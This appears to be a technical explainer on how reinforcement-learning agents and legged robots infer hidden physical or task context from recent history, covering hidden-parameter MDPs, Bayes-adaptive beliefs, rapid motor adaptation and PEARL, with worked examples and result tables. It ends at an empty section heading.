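# Inferring hidden environment context from recent history: context encoders and recurrent world models

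## What is hidden environment context, and why must an agent use its history to infer it?

Hidden environment context is the part of an agent's surroundings that changes what its actions do but that its sensors do not measure. A walking robot may measure its joint angles and the tilt of its body, but not the friction of the floor or the weight of a pack on its back, although both alter the result of every motor command. The robot can infer them only by comparing the commands it sent with the motion that followed. Engineers build this inference into learned controllers in two main ways. Some train a separate network, called a context encoder, to turn the last few moments of experience into a short vector that describes the conditions. Others train a recurrent model to predict what the agent will observe next, and rely on the model's memory to retain any information about the conditions that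 improves the prediction.

Context encoders and recurrent world models are both used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP as having a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. One such step is a transition. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An MDP assumes that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so an optimal policy can ignore everything earlier. Model-free methods improve the policy directly from the rewards it earns. Model-based methods first learn a model of the transitions, called a world model,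 and then plan with it or train the policy on trajectories it predicts.

Trial and error on a real robot is slow and breaks things, so most training happens in physics simulators, and no simulator matches the real machine exactly. The standard remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), the simulator draws new masses, frictions and motor strengths at random, in the hope that the real robot will resemble some of the simulated ones. A training method can use these values as privileged information, but they are not available to the deployed policy.

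### Contextual and hidden-parameter MDPs

Two definitions make this precise. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) model settings such as websites whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender or device. Their contextual MDP is a tuple (C, S, A, M(c)), where C is the set of contexts, S and A are the sets of states and actions that all contexts share, and M maps each context c to an MDP with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. The context stays constant through an episode, and they study the case where the learner never sees it.

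Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, started from physical tasks, such as swinging bats of different weights and lengths. A small set of hidden parameters determines the dynamics, so transitions follow T(s′ | s, a, c), where c stands for these parameters. The value of c is drawn from a prior distribution when a task begins and stays fixed until the next task, and the agent knows when a new task begins. The reward function is the same for every task. Hallak and colleagues let rewards vary in their general definition and assume no distribution over contexts, but the two frameworks are nearly the same for a robot with unknown physics. Later authors have used looser definitions. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the hidden parameter also affects the reward and may drift within an episode.

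If c were part of the state, the process would again be an ordinary MDP, but the agent would see only part of that state. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris point out that it is a mild kind of POMDP, because the hidden part never changes and the agent observes everything else. The best policy still depends, as in any POMDP, on the history of observations and actions, or on a summary that keeps all the relevant information in that history.

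*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a linear controller needs history. A single number x evolves as xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ, where u is the control and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, x grows without limit in both cases. A memoryless linear controller sets uₜ = k·xₜ, which stabilises the system only if |a + k| is below 1. That requires k between −2.1 and −0.1 for a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for a = −1.1, so no single k works for both. The controller uₜ = −0.21·xₜ₋₁, which looks one step back, stabilises both. Comparing the last two states reveals the sign of a, and this controller uses that information without computing a.

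*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) shows that a problem can become partially observed even when the agent's sensors miss nothing. An agent trained on a limited set of conditions is uncertain which environment it faces when it meets new ones, and that uncertainty alone makes the problem partially observed.

Not every hidden parameter is worth inferring. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the pole's mass and length in cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. This changed the dynamics but not the best policy, which was still to move left if the pole falls left. The current state may also already reveal the context. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measuring "predictive headroom", which is how much knowing the true context would still improve one-step prediction.

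### Belief and the Bayes-adaptive MDP

The summary that loses nothing relevant is the belief: the probability distribution over contexts given everything observed so far. Bayes' rule updates it after each transition,

bₜ₊₁(c) ∝ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, c) · bₜ(c),

so that contexts which made the observed outcome likely gain weight and the others lose it. The starting belief is the prior. Under domain randomisation the prior is simply the distribution from which the simulator draws its parameters, and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) treats it in exactly that way.

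Adding the belief to the state restores the Markov property, because the pair (s, b) contains all that the past can contribute. The result is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits to work by Duff in 2002. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equation for its optimal value:

V\*(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) · V\*(s′, b′) ],

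where the sum runs over next states s′, γ discounts later rewards, P(s′ | s, b, a) averages the transition probability over the belief, and b′ is the belief after the update. An action enters this equation twice, through the reward it earns and through the belief it leads to. A policy that solves the equation will therefore pay for information exactly when the information is worth the price. Nobody can solve it exactly at realistic size. With two possible contexts the belief is one number; with dozens of continuous parameters it is a distribution over a space of dozens of dimensions. Practical methods approximate the belief, or leave a network to learn some substitute.

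### A cart of unknown mass

Suppose a cart weighs either 1 kg or 2 kg, with equal probability. The agent pushes it with a force of 1 N for 0.1 s, which changes its speed by 0.10 m/s if the cart is light and 0.05 m/s if it is heavy. The agent measures this change with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05 m/s, as large as the difference between the two cases.

For Gaussian noise, a reading y changes the logarithm of the odds in favour of the light cart by 20 × (y − 0.075). A reading of 0.10 adds 0.5, a reading of 0.05 subtracts 0.5, and a reading halfway between changes nothing. If the cart is light, readings average 0.10, so each push adds 0.5 nats of evidence on average (a nat is the unit of log-odds in natural logarithms). Six pushes add 3 nats on average, and e³ is about 20, so the typical odds are 20 to 1, or a 95% belief in the right mass. Noise gives the contribution of each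 push a standard deviation of 1 nat, so the total after six pushes has a standard deviation of about 2.4 nats, and in roughly one run in nine the evidence favours the wrong mass.

If the agent does not push, both carts stand still, every reading is just noise, and the odds stay even no matter how long it waits. If it pushes with 2 N, the two possible speed changes are 0.10 m/s apart and each push yields 2 nats, four times as much. The agent's actions therefore determine what it can infer, and a longer history doesn't help if the actions in it are uninformative.

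Some hidden contexts cannot be distinguished by any action. If the motor's strength is also unknown, a 2 kg cart with a motor that delivers 2 N responds exactly like a 1 kg cart with a motor that delivers 1 N. This ambiguity is harmless on a level track, where only the ratio of force to mass affects the driving. A bigger problem arises when the task itself calls for actions that reveal little about the context. *Poke and Strike* (2025) considers robots that must strike an object with unknown physical properties, in tasks where the motions that reveal those properties differ from the motions that complete the task. It trains a separate exploration policy to identify the properties.

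### Caution, identification and retraining

Suppose the agent must bring the cart from rest to 0.2 m/s with a single 0.1 s push. The light cart needs a force of 2 N and the heavy one needs 4 N.

A cautious policy uses one rule for every context. The force that minimises the average squared error in speed is 2.4 N, which moves the light cart at 0.24 m/s and the heavy one at 0.12 m/s, so both miss the target speed. In robotics, *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) similarly warns that overly broad randomisation can bias learning towards risk-averse behaviour and degrade final performance. However, a cautious policy works from the first step and cannot misidentify the context. Hallak and colleagues suggest optimising for the worst case when episodes are too short to tell the contexts apart, but they add that this calculation is intractable for contextual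 MDPs.

An adaptive policy identifies the context and acts on it. It would give the cart a few test pushes, if the task allowed them, and then apply 2 N or 4 N. Its weights stay fixed after training, and only an internal estimate or memory changes at deployment. The policy performs poorly at first because, as Hallak and colleagues note, some loss is certain in every new episode until the agent has recognised the context. The policy also depends on its training contexts, because it has learned to interpret only the kinds of evidence they produced.

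The remaining response is to update the policy's weights at test time, which is meant for conditions that nobody thought to randomise. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, object that domain randomisation requires listing the relevant sources of variation in advance. Their method stores a small number of recent observations on the robot and periodically uses them to take a gradient step on the policy's weights. Because a deployed robot receives no rewards, the step raises the value predicted by a frozen critic, a network that learned to estimate future reward during training. They acknowledge that the shift that upset the policy also affects the critic, and that under severe shifts the updates can follow the critic's overconfident errors. They add a term that favours actions about which the critic is less certain, and report gains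 on simulated four-legged and humanoid robots and on a real four-legged Unitree Go2 with a weight on its calf. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, adapt a learned dynamics model to the deployed conditions and then adapt the policy to that model. They tested two-legged walking with a payload of 80% of the robot's own weight, and on an oiled floor.

These responses can be combined, but context encoders and recurrent world models are both ways to build the adaptive policy. The case for them begins with model-free policies that relied only on memory.

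### Recurrent policies that identify context on their own

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, the puck's friction and the delay between actions. In an earlier system, Yu and colleagues had trained a module to predict named parameters, such as mass and friction, and pass them to the policy. Peng and colleagues objected that someone must then decide which parameters matter, which is difficult for complex systems. They instead used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, and fed the current state and the previous action into its memory branch. Only the critic received the true parameters, and only in training, so the policy had to infer the dynamics from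 its own history.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Feedforward, with the last 8 states and actions | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Feedforward, current state only | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Feedforward, current state only, no randomisation | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

Randomisation made by far the largest difference. Memory also helped, but how much is less certain, because the standard errors on the real arm were 0.06 for the LSTM and 0.14 for the memoryless policy, so the two ranges almost touch. A window of eight past steps helped surprisingly little on hardware. In *VIRAL* (2025), which trained humanoid robots to move about and handle objects, policies with a history also consistently outperformed a single-step one. However, success rates don't show what a memory contains. A recurrent policy might do better because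 it smooths out sensor noise, without having identified anything about its environment.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) examined the memory of an LSTM policy trained to manipulate a cube with a humanlike robot hand. During training, an automatic procedure widened the randomisation ranges as the policy improved. In 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each, the average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds after the first flip and settled near 4 seconds. The averages include only trials that reached all 50 flips, because times could otherwise have fallen simply because trials in harder environments ended earlier.

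Next, they erased the LSTM's memory mid-trial without changing the physics, and flips slowed abruptly before speeding up again. When they instead kept the memory and resampled the physical parameters, flips also slowed, and the hand failed more often than after an erasure, presumably because the policy was still acting on the old dynamics. The erasure shows that the memory mattered, but the policy may have lost something other than physical parameters, since an LSTM also remembers such things as which movement is under way.

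The team trained probes, small networks that read the LSTM's internal state and predict whether a parameter is above or below its average. At the start of a trial, the probes did no better than chance. Within seconds, their accuracy for the cube's size passed 80%, although training did not explicitly require the policy to record size. A finer probe, which sorted size into eight bins, left about 2 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 3, so the stored estimate was coarse. Wider randomisation in training was associated with better identification. For block-turning policies, probe accuracy on size after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% with the narrowest randomisation to 83% with the widest.

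Accuracy for the cube's mass was only 50–60%, hardly better than guessing. OpenAI attributes this to mass mattering less to the task. In support, it notes that a policy that tossed a block around to turn it stored more about mass than the Rubik's cube policy, which moved its cube slowly and deliberately. The cart example suggests another explanation, that gentle handling may yield too little evidence about mass for the information to reach the memory. The probe results don't distinguish between these explanations.

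In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) use a proof for an idealised case to explain why training on random environments produces this behaviour, even though the only objective is average reward. Their simulator is a set of M possible MDPs, one of which is the real environment, and training finds the history-dependent policy with the best average reward across the set. The sim-to-real gap is how much less reward this policy earns in the real environment, over an episode of H steps, than a policy made for that environment.

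A simple strategy is to try the actions on which the candidate environments differ, eliminate the environments that do not fit the results, and then play optimally for the one that remains. If this strategy loses at most C in any environment, the trained policy's losses summed over all M environments cannot exceed M·C, because the trained policy has the best average. No loss is negative, so its loss in the real environment is also at most M·C. The trained policy must therefore do nearly as well as one that identifies its environment, even though identification is not an explicit part of the training objective.

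If every two environments differ noticeably in at least one state and action, the gap grows only with powers of log H. Without that condition, it grows roughly as √H, so making an episode a hundred times longer makes the total gap about ten times larger and the gap per step about a tenth as large. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can achieve slower growth than √H in the worst case. They argue that a policy without memory cannot identify the environment, even implicitly, and that its worst-case loss grows in proportion to H.

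The assumptions are hard for a robot to meet. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time, which rules out irreversible mistakes such as falling over while testing a slippery floor. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to H. When parameters are continuous, the bound divides by the probability that randomisation produces an environment close to the real one, so very wide ranges weaken the guarantee. The proof also assumes that training finds the optimum.

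### A separate encoder or a recurrent world model

Chen and colleagues leave open how to train the policy and what form its memory takes. An engineer building an adaptive agent with a learned model must decide both. One option is a context encoder, a network that reads recent transitions and outputs a context vector ĉ, which the policy, the dynamics model or both receive as an extra input. The encoder can have its own training target, such as the privileged parameters or the accuracy of predictions made with ĉ. The other option is to skip the separate encoder and let a recurrent world model, such as the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) in the DreamerV3 agent, carry the context in the memory it uses for everything else.

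Agents with separate context encoders and agents with recurrent world models work in similar ways. Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), in *MAMBA*, compared VariBAD, which has a separate encoder, to Dreamer and found the same structure in both: a recurrent network that learns by predicting observations and rewards, and a policy that acts on that network's state. The policy's training signal doesn't reach the recurrent network in either agent, unlike in the puck-pushing arm and the robot hand, whose memories were trained to earn reward. A memory that learns from prediction may store an object's mass even if the task never needs it. It may also drop a mass that the task does need, if that mass barely affects the model's predictions. A separate encoder lets the designer aim a training signal directly at the context, but it requires another network, another loss to balance and a decision about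 how much history to feed it. A recurrent world model avoids these additions, but it keeps the context only to the extent that doing so reduces its prediction loss.

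## How does rapid motor adaptation learn to estimate hidden conditions?

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) trains a context encoder using privileged information, in this case the simulator's true parameters. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed it so that the Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, could walk over varied ground without a camera. They first trained a walking policy that receives an encoding of those parameters. They then trained a second network to reproduce the encoding from the robot's recent motion, so that the policy could run where the parameters are unknown. This is a form of teacher–student training, in which the teacher acts on privileged information and the student uses only what the real robot can sense.

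### Phase one: a policy that knows the parameters

The simulator generates uneven terrain and randomises friction, payload, centre of mass and motor strength. The context c consists of 17 numbers: the payload's mass and position (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground under the feet. An encoder network μ compresses them into a vector of eight numbers, μ(c). The policy receives this vector, its previous action, and 30 measurements of joint angles, joint speeds, body tilt and foot contacts. It outputs target angles for the 12 joints.

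Reinforcement learning trains μ and the policy together. The reward increases with forward speed up to 0.35 m/s and penalises wasted work, jerky motion and hard footfalls. The training doesn't specify what μ's eight output numbers should represent, so μ learns to separate two environments only where the policy gets more reward by treating them differently. This phase takes 1.2 billion simulated steps, about a day on a desktop computer.

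At each step of an episode, the simulator has a 0.4% chance of drawing new context parameters. At 100 steps per second, the context changes every 2.5 seconds on average, so the robot has to keep re-estimating its conditions while it walks.

### Phase two: a student that learns from its own mistakes

The context encoder φ reads the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of motion, and outputs an estimate ĉ of the teacher's encoding. It is a small convolutional network that looks for patterns along the time axis. With μ and the policy frozen, φ minimises the squared error

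L(φ) = ‖ĉ − μ(c)‖², where ĉ = φ(the last 50 states and actions).

This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator knows c at every step. It takes about three hours.

The choice of training data matters more than the loss. Kumar and colleagues have the simulated robot walk using φ's estimates from the start, when φ has random weights and its output is meaningless. The simulator labels the resulting stumbles with the correct μ(c), φ learns from them, and the robot walks again using the improved estimates. Recording the teacher as it walks with the true encoding would be simpler, but they rejected this because the recordings would contain only good walking. On a real robot, a poor estimate causes a bad step, which produces a history unlike any in the recordings, and the next estimate may be even worse. The idea comes from DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm in which the expert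 labels the situations that the learner's own behaviour leads to.

### Why the student estimates an encoding and not the parameters

In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) predicted the parameters themselves, an older approach that Peng and colleagues later rejected. Their online system identification module takes the last three steps as input and passes its predictions to a "universal policy". They also collected data while the policy acted on the module's own wrong estimates, as RMA later did. They tested the system only in simulation. When the true parameters were outside the training range, the policy did better with the predicted values than with the true ones. This is probably because the policy had not trained on such values, while the module tends to output values close to those it saw in training.

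Kumar and colleagues give two reasons for estimating μ(c) rather than the raw parameters. First, some parameters have identical effects on everything the robot can measure, like the mass and motor strength of the cart in the earlier example, so no estimator can separate them. The history does reveal their combined effect, and an encoding may hold only that. Second, the estimate doesn't need to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action. A loss on the raw parameters would train the network to estimate the strength of each motor even when the gait doesn't depend on it.

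This argument is incomplete, however, because phase one does not prevent μ from encoding a quantity that helps the teacher but cannot be inferred from the student's history.

### Results in simulation and on the robot

At deployment the policy runs at 100 Hz and the encoder at 10 Hz, without synchronisation, so the policy uses the most recent ĉ. The encoder can run less often because the conditions change more slowly than the legs move, and this suits a cheap onboard computer. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that took the whole history as input. It produced an unnatural gait, performed poorly in simulation and could run at only 10 Hz on the robot.

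The simulated tests of rapid motor adaptation used slightly wider ranges of conditions than training, such as payloads up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg. The results are averages over 1,000 episodes for each of three trained policies.

| Controller | Success | Time before falling, as a share of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the true encoding | 76.2% | 0.86 |
| RMA | 73.5% | 0.85 |
| One robust policy with no context input | 62.4% | 0.80 |
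| Explicit system identification | 56.5% | 0.74 |
| RMA with the encoder switched off | 52.1% | 0.75 |
| Encoding tuned on 40,000 steps of test experience | 41.7% | 0.65 |

The robust policy is the fairest baseline for measuring how much context helps, because it was trained without any. Knowing the exact context raises the success rate by about 14 percentage points, and RMA gains 11 of those points. Explicitly identifying the parameters did worse than ignoring context. Kumar and colleagues conclude that estimating the parameters is difficult and unnecessary, which fits their argument, but they report no estimation errors that would show where it went wrong. The method in the last row of the table was almost certain to fail, because it adapts slowly and the test conditions changed about once a second. These changes also make RMA's result more impressive, since by a simple calculation its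 half-second window included a change about 40% of the time.

Tests on the real A1 compared RMA only with the manufacturer's controller and with RMA's own policy without the encoder, to avoid damaging the robot. With RMA, the robot carried payloads of up to 12 kg, which is its own weight and twice the heaviest payload in training. Without the encoder, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward at loads above 8 kg. With RMA, it crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs, walked down outdoor stairs in 70% and never failed on sand or mud. Most indoor figures come from five trials each. On the oily sheet, components of ĉ shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted after its gait recovered, as expected if they represent the surface rather than the stumble.

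### Retraining the policy on imperfect estimates

RMA loses little performance on the A1, but two-legged robots tolerate errors less well. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) applied it to Cassie, a life-sized biped, in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*. They compressed 147 environment parameters into eight numbers and gave the encoder about two seconds of history. The encoder's error stayed high in phase two, presumably because the robot's motion does not reveal everything in the encoding. The policy then performed much worse because it had learned to rely completely on its context input.

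In the cart example, suppose that the encoding is simply the cart's mass, and that 1 kg and 2 kg are still equally likely. The estimate with the lowest squared error is their average, 1.5 kg. A policy trained on exact masses would respond with 3 N, the correct force for a 1.5 kg cart. But the cart's mass is either 1 kg or 2 kg, and the best force for an agent that can't tell which is still the cautious policy's 2.4 N. With 3 N, the average squared error in speed is more than 50% higher. The policy applies the wrong force even though the estimate is as good as it can be, because a single averaged vector doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

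A-RMA adds a third phase. It freezes the encoder and trains the policy further with reinforcement learning, now using the encoder's estimate ĉ as input. In the cart example, the policy would learn to apply 2.4 N when ĉ is 1.5.

| Version, in simulation | Mean time to fall (20 s at most) | Return | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with privileged information | 14.2 s | 340.0 | 0.28 |
| A-RMA | 14.0 s | 335.8 | 0.30 |
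| RMA | 11.4 s | 273.6 | 0.92 |
| A-RMA, estimate frozen after the first step | 7.1 s | 158.5 | 0.64 |

A-RMA recovers nearly all of the loss. However, the averages are over only 10 episodes, and A-RMA's policy also received reinforcement learning that RMA's did not. The frozen version is a weak test of continual updating, because at the first step there is hardly any motion to learn from. On hardware, one A-RMA policy walked over a wet plastic sheet, stepped on loose foam and planks, and towed a load of about 40 kg on wheels.

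Later work on Cassie gives reason to doubt that the phases are needed. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) compares eight designs on walking, running and jumping, with three training runs for each. The best design trains the history encoder and the policy together by reinforcement learning, and it roughly matches the privileged teacher in simulation. RMA fails to learn running. A-RMA comes close to the best design but needs considerably more training data. When the real robot was told to walk on the spot, it moved forward under RMA, drifted sideways under A-RMA and stayed nearly in place under the jointly trained policy.

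This seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, who found that a single network given the history walked badly. On Cassie, two seconds of encoded history did better than a short history only when the policy also received the last four steps directly, which may explain the difference. However, all eight designs used the same training settings, which may have suited some of them better than others.

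### What a fully informed teacher cannot pass on

RMA's first limit is that it needs the simulator's parameters as labels. Phase two therefore cannot run on recordings from a real robot, and a property that the simulator doesn't model has no label. The A1's simulator had no soft ground. The robot still crossed foam and a mattress, but φ could respond to them only with encodings it had learned for other conditions.

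The student is also limited to the information in its window. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that when a student trained to copy a privileged teacher's actions cannot tell situations apart, it can learn only the average of the teacher's actions across them. RMA has the same problem, except that its student averages encodings instead of actions. A longer window may help, but *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), which implements RMA on a humanoid, cuts the window from 50 steps to 15 because the robot has more measurements per step and long histories made training difficult.

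A more fundamental limit is that RMA does not learn actions whose only purpose is to gain information. The teacher already receives the context as input, so a test push would use time or energy without adding information. It therefore never learns to make one, and the student inherits its policy. Collecting data with the student's own estimates does not fix the policy, because the labels correct only the estimates. RMA probably works anyway because every step loads the motors and presses on the ground, which makes walking itself a good test. A-RMA's third phase could in principle reward movements that reveal the context, since the policy's success now depends on ĉ, but Kumar, Li and colleagues do not report testing this.

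Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, describe the lack of information-gathering actions as a well-documented failure of learning from a privileged expert. They also bound the loss of a student that, at each step, samples a hidden state from a correct belief and acts as the teacher would in that state. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, the student loses at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the most likely hidden state is wrong. A single step at even odds raises this bound to at least 1, which makes it useless, so the bound guarantees something only where the observations reveal the hidden state almost at once.

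The separate exploration policy in *Poke and Strike* is one way around this limit. A robot arm gets one attempt to strike a puck to a goal beyond its reach. *Poke and Strike* first trains a privileged task policy, as in RMA. It then measures how quickly that policy's success rate falls as it corrupts the policy's input for each physical property, and rewards a second policy for movements that bring every estimate within the tolerance the task requires. The robot pokes the puck until its uncertainty about these properties is low enough, then strikes. It succeeds 90% of the time after less than 1.2 seconds of poking on average, while the baselines that need no retraining at test time reach at most 40%.

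*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) changes the teacher instead, by subtracting from its reward a penalty for disagreeing with the student. In one maze example, only the teacher can tell a safe shortcut from lava. A teacher trained without the penalty takes the shortcut, where the student cannot follow, while a penalised teacher goes around. The penalty can also produce something like information gathering. In a drone simulation, the teacher did not need a camera but learned to point it forward, because the student could then see the obstacles and agree with the teacher.

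Finally, the training conditions should cover whatever the robot will meet, as Kumar and colleagues note. The 12 kg payload result shows that performance need not drop sharply at the edge of the training range, but the method doesn't guarantee a sensible ĉ beyond it.

### What robot builders do now

Training a privileged teacher first and a student afterwards is still common. *APEX* (2026), on humanoids that climb onto high platforms, describes this approach as widely used for legged robots, and *PROOF* (2026) freezes its teacher and then trains a recurrent student that uses a depth camera. In many of these systems the hidden information is mainly the shape of the terrain, which a camera can capture, so their success is weaker evidence about whether robots can infer mass or friction from motion.

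Much recent work modifies the scheme to fix the faults described above. *SOLO* (2026) finishes training by fine-tuning the student on estimated terrain, much as A-RMA does with ĉ. Other papers limit the information available to the teacher. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) gives the teacher's policy only quantities that the student can infer and reserves the rest for the critic. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) withholds contact information from the teacher's policy for the same reason, and *RAIL* (2026) restricts the teacher to a representation that the student can also compute from its observations.

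A third group trains teacher and student at the same time. In *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026), all the simulated robots share one policy, but 85% act on the teacher's encoding and 15% on the student's estimate, so the policy is exposed to estimation errors throughout training. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) starts with the teacher alone and gradually switches robots to the student. *RAIWAY* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Regularized Online Adaptation, which adds a penalty, missing from RMA's phase one, that keeps the teacher's encoding predictable from the robot's history.

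The main alternative drops the teacher and gives privileged information only to the critic, as Peng and colleagues did with their puck-pushing arm. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) calls this asymmetric actor–critic design a key paradigm for humanoid walking. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) warns that the policy may struggle to learn complex behaviour from reward alone when the critic has much more information than the policy. *HuMBLE* (2026) partly supports this. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, single-stage training recovered some gaits but preserved the variety of the motion data less reliably than teacher–student training did. The Cassie comparison favoured single-stage training, so the better choice seems to depend on the task. Teacher–student training remains the usual approach,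 but RMA's version, in which the policy never trains on the student's estimates, is now one of many.

### What carries over to model-based learning

RMA is model-free, so it cannot plan or generate imagined trajectories. Its encoding holds information that helps the policy earn reward, which may differ from the information a dynamics model needs to predict well.

The estimator is easy to reuse in a model-based agent. A dynamics model can take μ(c) as an input during training and ĉ at deployment, but it then has the same fault, because a model trained on exact contexts will make errors when given averaged ones. The encoder should also learn from histories that its own estimates helped to produce. A model-based agent can train the encoder without labels for c, by using how well ĉ helps to predict the next state.

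Training can also combine the two kinds of signal. *JEPLO* (2026), a system for legged robots with a laser scanner, trains a recurrent predictive model only on its own prediction loss. A student encoder takes that model's hidden state as memory, along with the robot's recent joint and body measurements, and learns to match a privileged teacher's encoding.

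## How do PEARL and related meta-learning methods infer the task they are in?

RMA's encoder needs the simulator's true parameters as labels, but researchers in meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) have built encoders that don't. A meta-RL agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a little experience. Each task is an MDP, and tasks may differ in their rewards as well as their physics, so the hidden context c can include a goal's location or the agent's target running speed. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL, an agent whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over the context vector ĉ, whereas RMA's outputs a single estimate.

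### One Gaussian factor per transition

PEARL's encoder reads one transition at a time: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. For each transition xᵢ it outputs the mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² of a Gaussian over ĉ, called a factor. PEARL's approximation to the belief, its posterior, is the product of all the factors:

q(ĉ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ N(ĉ; μ₁, σ₁²) × … × N(ĉ; μₙ, σₙ²).

Before the first transition, PEARL uses a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension.

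A product of Gaussians is itself Gaussian, and Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, write out the rule for combining them. The precision of the product (one divided by its variance) is the sum of the factors' precisions, and its mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision. Suppose that ĉ is a single number, that the first transition gives a mean of 2.0 with variance 1, and that the second gives a mean of 1.2 with variance 0.25. Then

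1/σ² = 1/1 + 1/0.25 = 5, so σ² = 0.2, and

μ = (1 × 2.0 + 4 × 1.2) / 5 = 1.36.

The standard deviation is about 0.45, smaller than that of either factor (1 and 0.5). The mean lies closer to 1.2 because the second transition has four times the weight of the first. Another transition with variance 0.25 would raise the precision to 9 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.33. An uninformative transition, such as a cart standing still because nobody pushed it, can receive a factor with a very large variance, which hardly changes the product.

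However, the variance of the product doesn't depend on whether the factors agree. Means of 2.0 and −2.0 would also have given a variance of 0.2. PEARL's posterior therefore narrows with every transition, even if the factors disagree, as they might in an environment unlike any in training.

PEARL multiplies together one factor per transition, so the order of the transitions does not affect the result. Rakelly and colleagues argue that ignoring order loses nothing in a fully observed MDP, and Bayes' rule supports them, since each transition multiplies the belief by a likelihood. The argument holds only if the context stays fixed and the agent observes the full state. RMA's simulator was designed to break the first condition by changing the ground and payload every few seconds. After such a change, a product of factors would still give evidence from the old surface as much weight as evidence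 from the new one. The second condition fails if, for example, a robot cannot measure its joint speeds, because the order of its readings then contains information that no single transition does.

### Training the encoder through the critic

PEARL builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a critic Q together with an actor, a policy that learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. Both receive a sample of ĉ as an extra input. The encoder has no target of its own and minimises

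L(encoder) = [Q(s, a, ĉ) − (r + V̄(s′, ĉ))]² + β · KL(q(ĉ | history) ‖ N(0, 1)),

with the discount factor left out for simplicity. The squared term is the critic's error, the gap between its prediction and the reward r plus the estimated value V̄ of the next state. Its gradient passes from the critic through the sampled ĉ into the encoder, so the encoder learns to separate two tasks when separating them improves the value predictions. The KL term measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Penalising it discourages the encoder from storing details that do not help, which reduces overfitting to the training tasks. Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder to maximise the actor's returns or to reconstruct states and rewards, and the critic's loss worked better.

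PEARL uses soft actor-critic, which can learn from old transitions that most earlier meta-RL methods discarded. But at test time the encoder receives only data from the current policy, so PEARL trains it on recently collected transitions and trains the actor and critic on the entire replay buffer. Performance fell significantly when the encoder was also trained on the entire buffer. A recurrent encoder performed about as well as PEARL's product of Gaussians but trained more slowly.

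On six simulated locomotion benchmarks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than earlier methods, and its final performance was 50–100% higher on five of the six. One of those earlier methods, RL², is a recurrent policy trained by reward alone, much like the LSTM of Peng and colleagues, but it also receives past rewards as input. The scores are averages over three training runs and count only the reward earned after two practice episodes in each new task.

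### What posterior sampling costs

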